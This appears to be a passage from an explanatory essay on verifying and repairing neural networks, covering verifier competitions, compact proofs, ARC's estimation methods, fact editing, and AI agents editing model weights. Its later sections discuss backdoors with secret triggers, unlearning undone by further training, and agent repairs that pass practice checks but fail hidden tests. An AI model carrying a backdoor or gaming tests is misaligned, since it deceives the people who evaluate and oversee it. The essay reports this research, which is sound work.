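A verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, can reach the better bound in two ways. It can track how each unit depends on x. Between −1 and 1, relu(x) is at most (1 + x)/2, and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two bounds, x cancels and leaves 1. It can also split the problem into cases. If x is positive, the second unit is 0 and the first is at most 1. If x is negative, the first is 0 and the second is at most 1.

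In a large network, the gaps between the lines and the true values add up, so current verifiers combine both methods. They first compute bounds with straight lines. If these are too loose to prove the property, they pick a unit that might or might not be active and compute tighter bounds separately for the active and inactive cases. Twenty such units could produce more than a million cases, but the verifier drops a case once its bounds are tight enough to prove the property. The search requires no knowledge of what any unit represents, and it ends with a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or a timeout.

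### What verifiers can prove

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. A tool called α,β-CROWN came first out of 13 in 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). It also won in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

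Most of the properties concern local robustness. The verifier takes one photograph, for example, and tries to prove that no small change to its pixels alters the network's answer. A typical limit is one step on the 0-to-255 scale for each colour value. Engineers can state such a property without specifying what a cat or a road sign looks like, but the proof covers only that photograph and slightly altered versions of it.

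Some properties are closer to an ordinary specification. For example, Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, and one kind of property requires the prediction to move in the right direction as the sensor readings change. The company hopes that proving such properties will help with certification.

These are some of α,β-CROWN's results from 2026:

| Networks | Weights in each | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Unresolved |
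|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGG16 was the largest network in both years. Llama 3.3 70B, the language model in the AuditBench experiment, has about 500 times as many weights. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. Some VGG16 properties are easier to prove because they allow only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers are tiny but hard to verify, because they contain operations that are harder to bound than relu and because the benchmark's designers removed the cases a simple method could prove.

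Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify. One such network classified 83.5% of test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to two steps. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Verifiers have bugs too. The organisers marked 94 results from the tool NeuralSAT and one from α,β-CROWN as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers can catch a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample or they knew the answer beforehand. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and got full marks. ACT may have better bounds or an undetected bug, and the score doesn't show which.

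The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results in the main part of the competition, although its developers had created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Ladner and colleagues eventually want verifiers to supply certificates, so that nobody has to trust the tool or its developers. Even with a certificate, a proof might not apply to the running network, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. This rounding can matter when a property holds by a very narrow margin.

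### Shorter proofs from a partial explanation

Verifiers work without an account of what a network has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such an account makes proofs easier. They trained 151 small transformers, simple versions of the networks behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

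The researchers first worked out how the networks found the largest number in a sequence. A transformer gives each number a share of its attention, which determines how much that number influences the output. In these networks, a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one. With 10, 20, 30 and 40, for example, 40 would get more than 200,000 times as much attention as 30. The network then copied whatever it attended to most. The order of the numbers and a direct connection from the last number to the output made almost no difference.

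Next, they wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. They proved that each program never overstates the accuracy of any network of this design. They measured the length of a proof by how many arithmetic operations its program needs.

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network's internals, but takes about 140 trillion operations.

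A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention blends the contributions of the numbers. Suppose the sequence is 10, 20, 40, 30. If the network is right about every sequence made from 40, the final 30 and one of the other two numbers, it must also be right about the original. The program therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst about their order, which the researchers knew hardly mattered.

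Using more of the explanation can make the proofs even shorter. Since attention rises steadily with the size of a number, the program can treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst about which of them is present. Some versions also replace the table of attention scores with its main pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, and add an allowance for the error.

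| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1.1 billion |
| Check at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Group them and simplify the attention table | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The last column is the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the separate numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the structure used in the proof is right. For brute force, that means 64 output scores for each of the 17 million sequences.

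Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof. Shorter proofs generally left less unexplained but guaranteed a lower accuracy, and some of the shortest guaranteed only 28% or almost nothing. The last two rows show that this was not always so. The quality of the explanation also mattered. Among proofs of similar length that simplified the attention table, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks whose table was close to a single pattern.

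### The unexplained residue

The guarantees fell even though the researchers had a good account of how these networks worked, close to level 4. Removing the effect of word order on attention hardly changed average accuracy, but a proof has to allow for the most harm that a part could do, even if the part seems unimportant in tests.

These allowances grow quickly when small errors pass through several steps. Suppose a calculation contains 100 unexplained errors, each +0.1 or −0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 1. A proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless someone can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. In the transformers, the attention table is the product of several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each of these separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and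 the guarantee became useless.

Engineers rarely have to explain why small errors don't build up in a digital circuit. In an adder, for example, the invariant accounts for every digit exactly, so no error is left to accumulate. Training doesn't produce that kind of exactness, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why random errors in a network don't build up.

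*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade explanations of networks, because a better explanation should allow a tighter guarantee from a shorter proof. This is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible. However, a weak guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong, because a correct account of the main mechanism can still leave a remainder that nobody can bound with a short proof. The experiment used single-layer networks and an artificial task, and the researchers learned nothing important from its proofs.

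### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case allowances with estimates of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, is developing such estimates by calculating a network's likely behaviour from its weights, treating quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them.

In the two-unit network, if x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, each unit averages 1/4, so the output averages 1/2. This estimate is exact, and calculating it doesn't require running the network. Now suppose a later layer multiplies the two units together. If we assume the units are independent, we estimate that their product averages 1/16, but it is always 0 because at least one unit is zero for every x. Leaving out a fact like this can make an estimate wrong, whereas it only makes a bound looser.

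Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, applied this approach to networks with random weights and random inputs. Their program tracks the averages of the activations from layer to layer and how pairs of activations vary together. For greater accuracy, it also tracks relationships among three or more activations. They proved that, for wide enough networks of a fixed depth, the program can match the accuracy of random sampling while running faster by a factor equal to the number of units in a layer. The proof assumes that the units apply polynomials, such as squaring, instead of relu, but their main experiments used relu. With four hidden layers of 256 units, their method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

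The advantage was greater for rare events. A tester who runs N samples learns almost nothing about events much rarer than one in N. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the new method, using about as many operations as N samples would take, sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than one in N to within 30%. The center hopes that similar estimates could eventually reveal a model that behaves well on every training input but would behave badly on others.

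So far the method works only on untrained networks. It gets worse as networks get deeper, and in practice it is often slower than sampling because the researchers have not optimised it for real hardware. Training also creates specific relationships among activations that the method would miss. ARC thinks the method will need "advice" about which ones to track, but has not yet shown how to produce it. A hidden fault in a trained model probably depends on such relationships, so these results are not yet evidence that the method could find one.

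The Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't expect people to read the explanations of neural networks it hopes to find. According to its *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to a human, as long as an algorithm can use it. It would resemble a long machine-written proof, but wouldn't guarantee that its conclusions are correct. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director calls the plan to find such explanations and use them to detect misaligned models "an ambitious bet".

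### Why good conduct is harder to prove than addition

A proof about an adder starts from an equation that defines the right answer for every pair of numbers. The proofs about small transformers had an equally clear standard, that the output should be the largest of four numbers, and a complete list of possible inputs. ARC's estimates also need a formal description of the inputs and of what counts as a bad output. Wu and colleagues say developers might have both for board games, formal mathematics and simulated physical environments.

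No such specification exists for the good conduct of a language model. "Don't deceive the user" is clear enough to guide a person, but nobody can turn it into a formula that separates deceptive answers from honest ones in every conversation. Whether an answer is deceptive can depend on facts about the world and on what the user already knows. Developers could use a second neural network as a judge and try to prove that it would approve of every answer. Such a proof would not show that the answers are honest, because the judge can be wrong.

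A large language model also has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Models read websites, files and messages from other people too, and developers cannot list the contents of these in advance. A circuit can also have too many inputs to test, but its regular structure lets a short proof cover them all. Nobody has found comparable structure in the behaviour of a large language model.

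Local robustness doesn't transfer easily to text either. A tiny change to a photograph's pixels shouldn't change what it shows, but adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning, and the answer should then change. For the sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP, researchers worked around this by rewriting a sentence in several ways that kept its meaning. A language model turned each version into a list of numbers, and the verifier checked a small classifier on every point in a box containing those lists.

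The proof covers the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers. A rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. The benchmark's designers suggest using verified classifiers to filter requests before they reach a larger model. Such a filter could have its own guarantee, but the guarantee would not cover what the larger model does with the requests that pass.

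## Can a neural network be repaired without understanding it?

Developers can learn that a neural network has a fault from an audit, a counterexample from a verifier or a run of complaints. They usually repair it by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the failure. If a network misreads snow-covered road signs, for instance, developers collect photographs of such signs, label them correctly and train the network on them until it reads most of them correctly. They don't need to know which weights caused the fault or why. This is a repair at level 0, like the extra generations of evolution that restored Thompson's circuit after he moved it.

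### Side effects of further training

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the examples don't cover. *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) describes a repair to OmniLearned, a network that classifies jets, the sprays of particles from accelerator collisions. One very weak extra particle should barely affect a jet's classification, but when the researchers added a photon with 0.1% of a jet's momentum, the share of jets from W bosons that the network accepted fell from 80% to 54%. They traced the fault to the training data, in which one dataset included weaker neutral particles than another. The network had learned to treat such a particle as a sign of which dataset a jet came from.

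Fine-tuning the whole body of the network and its classifier removed most of the fault, but also more than halved the network's response to real physical changes in the jets. The researchers did better by training only certain modules in the body, where their analysis had placed the fault. That version passed all their checks, though they warn that fine-tuning guarantees nothing about behaviour they didn't test. They could have fine-tuned the network without a diagnosis, but the diagnosis helped them limit that loss of response.

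Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, deliberately gave four vision models faults that can occur when developers move a model to a new system, such as receiving images with red and blue swapped. Fine-tuning recovered little of the performance lost to structural faults like these, and it often lowered scores, even for models with no fault. The researchers used only 200 to 500 labelled images, and more data would probably have helped. But swapping two sets of weights would undo the colour fault exactly, whereas fine-tuning trains the model to handle the odd-coloured images as if they were a new kind of image.

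Damage can also accumulate over many repairs. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim fine-tuned a language model on 10,000 new facts, one after another. At the end, the model could recall at most 36.3% of them, and its perplexity on text had risen above 1,000, which is roughly the uncertainty of guessing among a thousand equally likely words at each step. Kim was promoting an alternative, a separate store of facts outside the network, which answered 99.9% of the questions. The test was severe, since few developers would make 10,000 repairs in sequence without mixing in older training data.

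Some faults return after fine-tuning appears to have removed them. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper and colleagues studied methods meant to make language models forget dangerous knowledge, and could undo leading ones within 16 steps of further training. Learning the material from scratch would normally take much longer, so most of the knowledge had probably remained in the weights. Developers would not have discovered this by testing only the model's answers after the repair.

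### Rewriting a single fact

A more precise repair would change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a language model. For example, it could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and give directions consistent with that location.

The researchers first looked for where the model stored a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", recorded all its activations, and checked that it continued with "Seattle". They then added random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. Finally, they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Seattle" back. This procedure, called causal tracing, often identified the model's middle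 layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

ROME then edits a table of weights, W, in one of those layers. Let k be the list of activations that enters the table when the model reads about the Eiffel Tower, and v the list that would have to come out for the model to answer "Rome". A simplified version of the edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the model now has the new fact. For another subject with activations m, the output changes by (v − Wk) times (k·m)/(k·k), where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If k is (2, 0), the output for a subject with activations (0, 3) stays the same, but the output for one with (1, 3) changes by half of v − Wk. ROME's actual formula also adjusts for the activations that are common in ordinary text, to disturb other subjects as little as possible.

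In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase, Mohit Bansal and colleagues tested the ordinary engineering rule that one must find a fault before repairing it, which ROME had seemed to support. They edited facts at different layers and compared each edit's success with how strongly causal tracing had pointed to that layer. The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would work. The choice of layer mattered a great deal, but the best layers were often not those where tracing had placed the fact.

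An engineer can sometimes repair a fault without changing the broken part. If the fourth carry wire in an 8-bit adder is stuck at 0, an engineer could leave the wire alone and add a circuit at the output that works out when the carry is missing and adds 16. Likewise, causal tracing shows where information about a fact passes through a model, but an edit only needs a place where new weights can change the answer, which may be elsewhere.

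Hase and colleagues tested one way of locating facts, in models that weren't broken, so their result doesn't show that all diagnosis is useless. A trained network has no design to compare it with, so "the place where the fault is" may not have a single meaning. The phrase does have a single meaning when someone has altered a working network, because engineers can compare its weights with the originals to find what changed.

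### An edit that stopped a model from looping

On 2 November 2026, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) described a new kind of repair, in which GPT-6 Astra read and edited the weights of other networks. In weight-space programming, as this is called, the agent works out what to change by reasoning. It may not use training or gradients, which are calculated during training to determine which way to shift each weight.

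In the best-known experiment, they asked Astra to improve the mathematical ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 93% of its attempts at MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, the model repeated itself until it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra could run Python programs on the model's weights and run the model up to 50 times, each time on a batch of texts or practice problems.

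Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the edit from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each pairing useful reasoning with a version that went round in circles. The steering vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups at one layer. Scaling it to length 1 gives a direction u in which the activations move when the model loops.

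Astra then edited two layers. In each, a column of weights w adds a fixed pattern to the activations whenever its unit is active. The number u·w measures how hard that column pushes the model towards looping. Astra replaced w with

w − α(u·w)u.

When α is 1, the push disappears. When α is 6, a column that pushed by 2 towards looping now pushes by 2 − 12 = −10, which is away from looping. Astra tried different settings on practice problems, where the unedited model got about 9% right. Removing the push from every column raised this to 33%, while the same kind of edit in a random direction gave 12.5%. The best setting changed 64 columns in each layer with α = 6, and got 55%.

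This edit to 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 7.9% to 48.1%. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. The model also became about three times as good at following instructions, which loops had also made harder.

### Did the edit add any ability?

Takehi and colleagues tried the same experiment on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Astra raised its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. This suggests that the edit to Qwen removed an obstacle and did not teach the model any mathematics. Takehi and colleagues interpret the result the same way.

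Yang, Wang and Bai (2026), in *Steering Out of the Loop*, tested this further by comparing the edit with repairs that change no weights at all. They got these scores, in percentages of correct answers:

| Repair | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 13.7 |
| More randomness in choosing words | 17.6 | 33.2 |
| Forcing an answer after 8,192 tokens of reasoning | 33.4 | 53.7 |
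| Switching off written reasoning | 48.6 | 58.1 |
| Astra's edit | 51.7 | 67.6 |

Switching off the written reasoning recovered 93% of the edit's gain on MATH-500 and 82% on GSM8K. Yang and colleagues also examined the 426 MATH-500 problems on which the unedited model had looped in all four attempts. Of the edited model's correct answers to these, 97.7% were to problems that the unedited model could also solve with at least one of eight such changes. On a single attempt, the edit still did better than any of these changes, most clearly on GSM8K. But a developer who knew nothing about the model's internals could have got most of the benefit by changing a setting.

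Other methods could find a similar edit. Barry replaced most of Astra's search with a linear program, a standard calculation that finds the smallest change satisfying a list of limits. The limits required the edit to push the activations away from u during loops and barely change them during useful reasoning. This method kept Astra's choice of layers but used no language model to find the direction. Its edit scored 47.8% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests, and changed about an eighth as many weights. Each calculation took about a minute, whereas Astra had spent about eight hours on the part of the search it replaced. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) reports that very small edits found by ordinary gradient training can also stop the loops, in experiments that cost about $49 to run.

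The repair required knowing the direction in which activations move during a loop, which is a level 3 fact, but not why the model loops or how it solves equations. The random edit shows that knowing the direction mattered.

### How much can an agent read from weights?

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praises Takehi and colleagues for releasing complete logs and sorts their experiments by the strength of the evidence. He considers the evidence for the looping model's repair strong because the researchers measured it on many problems and others could check it. He also accepts the repair of a controller for a simulated car, which had failed in all 256 recorded attempts and succeeded in all 1,024 tests after one edit. However, Astra had only one run at each budget, and its edit reached just 14.1% on MATH-500 when it could run the language model 25 times instead of 50. The car result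 also covers only one edit to one controller.

Maier puts the experiments on reading weights in the weaker group. Astra named the game that a network played in all four cases, but the inputs had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles", which revealed a lot about the game. It did worse at finding a sycophantic model, one that flatters its users, and failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. After the researchers let it see which words each model attended to, it chose correctly in all three pairs, but random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

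Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that the announcement conflates two very different skills. Only the experiments on networks of up to 172,000 weights relied on reading raw numbers. Every experiment on a language model used Python programs to analyse the weights, and the repair of Qwen also used test runs. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, adds that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem and that the edit is a form of activation steering.

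Goedecke (2026) concludes in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that Astra did what a competent human researcher would have done. He says he would have compared looping and normal texts himself, found the weights that contributed most to the difference, and trimmed them. He likens editing weights to altering a compiled program, which is possible but usually worse than changing the source code and recompiling. He expects AI to help improve models mainly through better training.

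His argument is convincing about the method, which existing research had already described, but it has less bearing on how useful the agents are. An agent that does a scarce expert's work in hours is valuable to a developer with many faulty models, provided it can also handle faults that the prompt doesn't name. Takehi and colleagues' experiments provide little evidence on whether it can.

Li and colleagues had an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 look for and repair planted faults in models. In all but the first round, they didn't tell it whether a model had a fault. The agent repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and left all 21 sound ones alone. It repaired the model in 115 of the 124 runs in which it diagnosed the fault correctly, and in none of the 13 in which its diagnosis was wrong. Unlike in Hase and colleagues' experiments, the right diagnosis mattered a great deal, because each planted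 fault was a specific change that the agent could reverse once it knew what the change was.

They also used what they had learned from the agent's solutions to write a script that checked for known kinds of fault. The script repaired 30 of 48 faulty models for two of the tasks, and the agent repaired 33. But on five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired only four. Engineers can build a simple tool for the kinds of fault they understand, and the agent was most useful for kinds that no such tool yet covered.

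### Bench the Weights

In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) set a harder test of whether agents can find and repair unknown faults. They took 42 public networks, with 1 million to 230 million weights each, for tasks such as classifying images, processing language and recognising speech. An AI agent planted two or three faults in each network, altering at most 3% of the weights. It moved weights, reordered them or changed their signs but deleted none, so an exact repair always existed.

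The faults had to pass three checks. The altered weights had to look like normal ones. Shortcuts, such as retraining one layer on a few examples or removing the altered part, had to recover less than half of the lost performance. Undoing any one fault had to recover less than 20%. Most of the performance therefore returns only after more than one fault is fixed, so an agent that judges each repair by the score will see little reward for a correct first step.

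Nineteen AI models then tried to repair the networks, twice each. They had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times, but could not use gradients. Nobody told them that the network had been working before. They saw only its score and a higher score, which the researchers presented as that of another network with the same design. The measure of success is

recovery = (repaired score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score).

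If a classifier's accuracy was 71% originally, 12% with the faults and 49% after the repair, recovery is 37/59, or 63%. A problem counts as solved when recovery reaches 75%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
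| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4% | 0% |

Eleven of the problems were not solved by any model, but progress has been fast. Models released before September 2026 solved at most one problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 29% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved 73% in November.

Faro and colleagues found that locating the faults was easier than repairing them. By their measure, 13 of the 19 models found the faults in at least two thirds of their attempts. The most common failure was to make an edit in the right place and then undo it. In 85% of these cases, the edit had not raised the score. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol kept about half of the edits that did not raise the score, while most other models kept between a quarter and a third.

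The measure of finding a fault is loose, because it counts any edit to an altered table of weights and any correct guess at an altered layer. Many layers contained altered weights, so random guesses would often have been right. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a layer, it was right 85% of the time, but chance alone would have given 60%. The figure may therefore overstate how much some of the agents knew about the faults they were credited with finding.

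One text classifier had two faults, and both GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 repaired the first. Fable undid its repair when the score didn't change. Astra kept its repair because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones, and it went on to solve the problem. This evidence was independent of the score and relied on a level 3 fact about what normal layers look like. The more successful models also tended to run the network on the same examples before and after each edit, which makes small improvements easier to see.

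Weaker models often mistook a symptom for the cause, proposing that the network's final outputs needed readjusting. That diagnosis was right at most 11% of the time. Three models, Qwen4 Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, often reached 75% recovery on the practice examples but almost never on the hidden test. Their repairs resembled program patches that pass the tests but are still wrong.

Three models did better on nine of the problems when the researchers gave them two hours instead of 25 minutes. Average recovery rose from 25% to 83% for Gemini 4 Neon, from 50% to 65% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 27% to 58% for Claude Opus 5.5. The longer attempts also allowed 1,000 runs of the network instead of 50, and all three models typically used more than 50, so the extra time may not account for the whole gain. Even so, the standard 25-minute results partly measure how quickly an agent works, and a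 developer with a faulty network can usually wait two hours.

These problems differ from most faults in trained networks because the agents knew that a better score was possible, and each network contained hidden changes that they could reverse exactly. When a fault comes from poor training data, there is no working version of the network to restore. Success on this benchmark is therefore better evidence that agents can repair damaged networks than that they can repair badly trained ones.

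### Weaker results on language models

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) found agents less capable. Thirteen of its 42 tasks are repairs, such as stopping a language model from repeating itself or flattering users. Each is scored from 0 to 1, and the score falls if the edit damages the model's other abilities. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.57 on these tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.40 and DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 0.19. Of the four tasks about reasoning loops, Opus scored above zero on three, Claude Sonnet 5.5 on one, and the other models that tried them on none.

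The two benchmarks don't contradict each other. WeightBench didn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-6.1 Sol skipped the four loop tasks, so its average covers only nine repairs. If an automatic check flags an attempt for possible cheating, the attempt counts as zero until a person reviews it. Nobody had reviewed the flagged attempts, so the reported scores are lower bounds. Many tasks also have no known solution that uses only the access the agents had.

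One group of tasks tests whether an agent can tell if a repair is possible at all. An edit can unblock an ability the model already has, as in Qwen, but it can't easily supply knowledge the model never learned. The Claude models did about as well as random guessing at telling the two cases apart. An agent that can't recognise a missing ability may keep editing a model that needs more training.

### Repairs with a guarantee

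Agents and fine-tuning both rely on tests to show that a repair worked. Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur introduced a method with a stronger guarantee in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). The method works because a network of ReLU units is linear as long as the same units stay active.

A two-unit network has output p·relu(x) + q·relu(−x), with p = q = 1 and x between −1 and 1. A new specification requires that the output never exceed 0.8. For positive x, only the first unit is active, and the output is a straight line from 0 to p. For negative x, it is a straight line from 0 to q. A straight line is highest at one of its ends, so the specification is met if p ≤ 0.8 and q ≤ 0.8. The smallest change that satisfies both conditions is to set each weight to 0.8, which guarantees the limit for all the infinitely many values of x in the range.

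In a deeper network, changing an early weight could switch later units on or off, so the output would no longer depend on that weight in a simple way. Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid this by using the original network to decide which units are active, while an edited copy computes the output. A linear program can then find the smallest change to one layer that meets every listed requirement, or show that no such change exists. The engineer needs the weights and connections (level 2), but no explanation of what the network has learned.

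The guarantee covers only the listed requirements. In the small example, the output at x = 0.5 falls from 0.5 to 0.4, although the original value was not wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur had to measure such losses by testing, as developers do after fine-tuning. Covering a whole range of inputs also takes a lot of computation in large networks, because the range may contain a huge number of straight pieces.

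### Removing a fault that nobody can find

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that a model shows only when the input contains a secret trigger. Reading a model's weights can reveal that something is wrong. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to pick out small language models with backdoors from their weights alone. It succeeded in all 10 runs when the backdoor came from the original training, and in 7 out of 10 when it came from extra training afterwards. But it never found a trigger or described what the backdoor did.

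Even with full access to a network, auditors have no feasible way to detect some planted faults.

Shafi Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The user avoids running the model on the input that might contain the trigger. Suppose the right answer is always the input multiplied by some fixed number, with all arithmetic done modulo 101, so that 101 counts as 0. An attacker has made the model give a wrong answer for the input 50, but it gives the right answer for the other 100 possible inputs. The user wants the answer for 50 and doesn't know about the backdoor.

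The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks about 50 + 60, which is 9 on this clock, and about 60. If the fixed number is 7, the model returns 63 and 16. Subtracting gives 47, which is the right answer for 50, since 7 × 50 = 350 and 350 − 303 = 47. Each question by itself is equally likely to be any of the 101 inputs, so the chance that either one is the trigger is at most 2 in 101. The user can repeat this with new random numbers and take the most common result.

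Goldwasser and colleagues proved results of this kind for tasks in which the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple patterns. Their methods treat the model as a black box, but the user must know what form the right answers take and that the model gets most inputs right. For most uses of a language model, nobody knows a rule for working out the answer to one question from the answers to random others.
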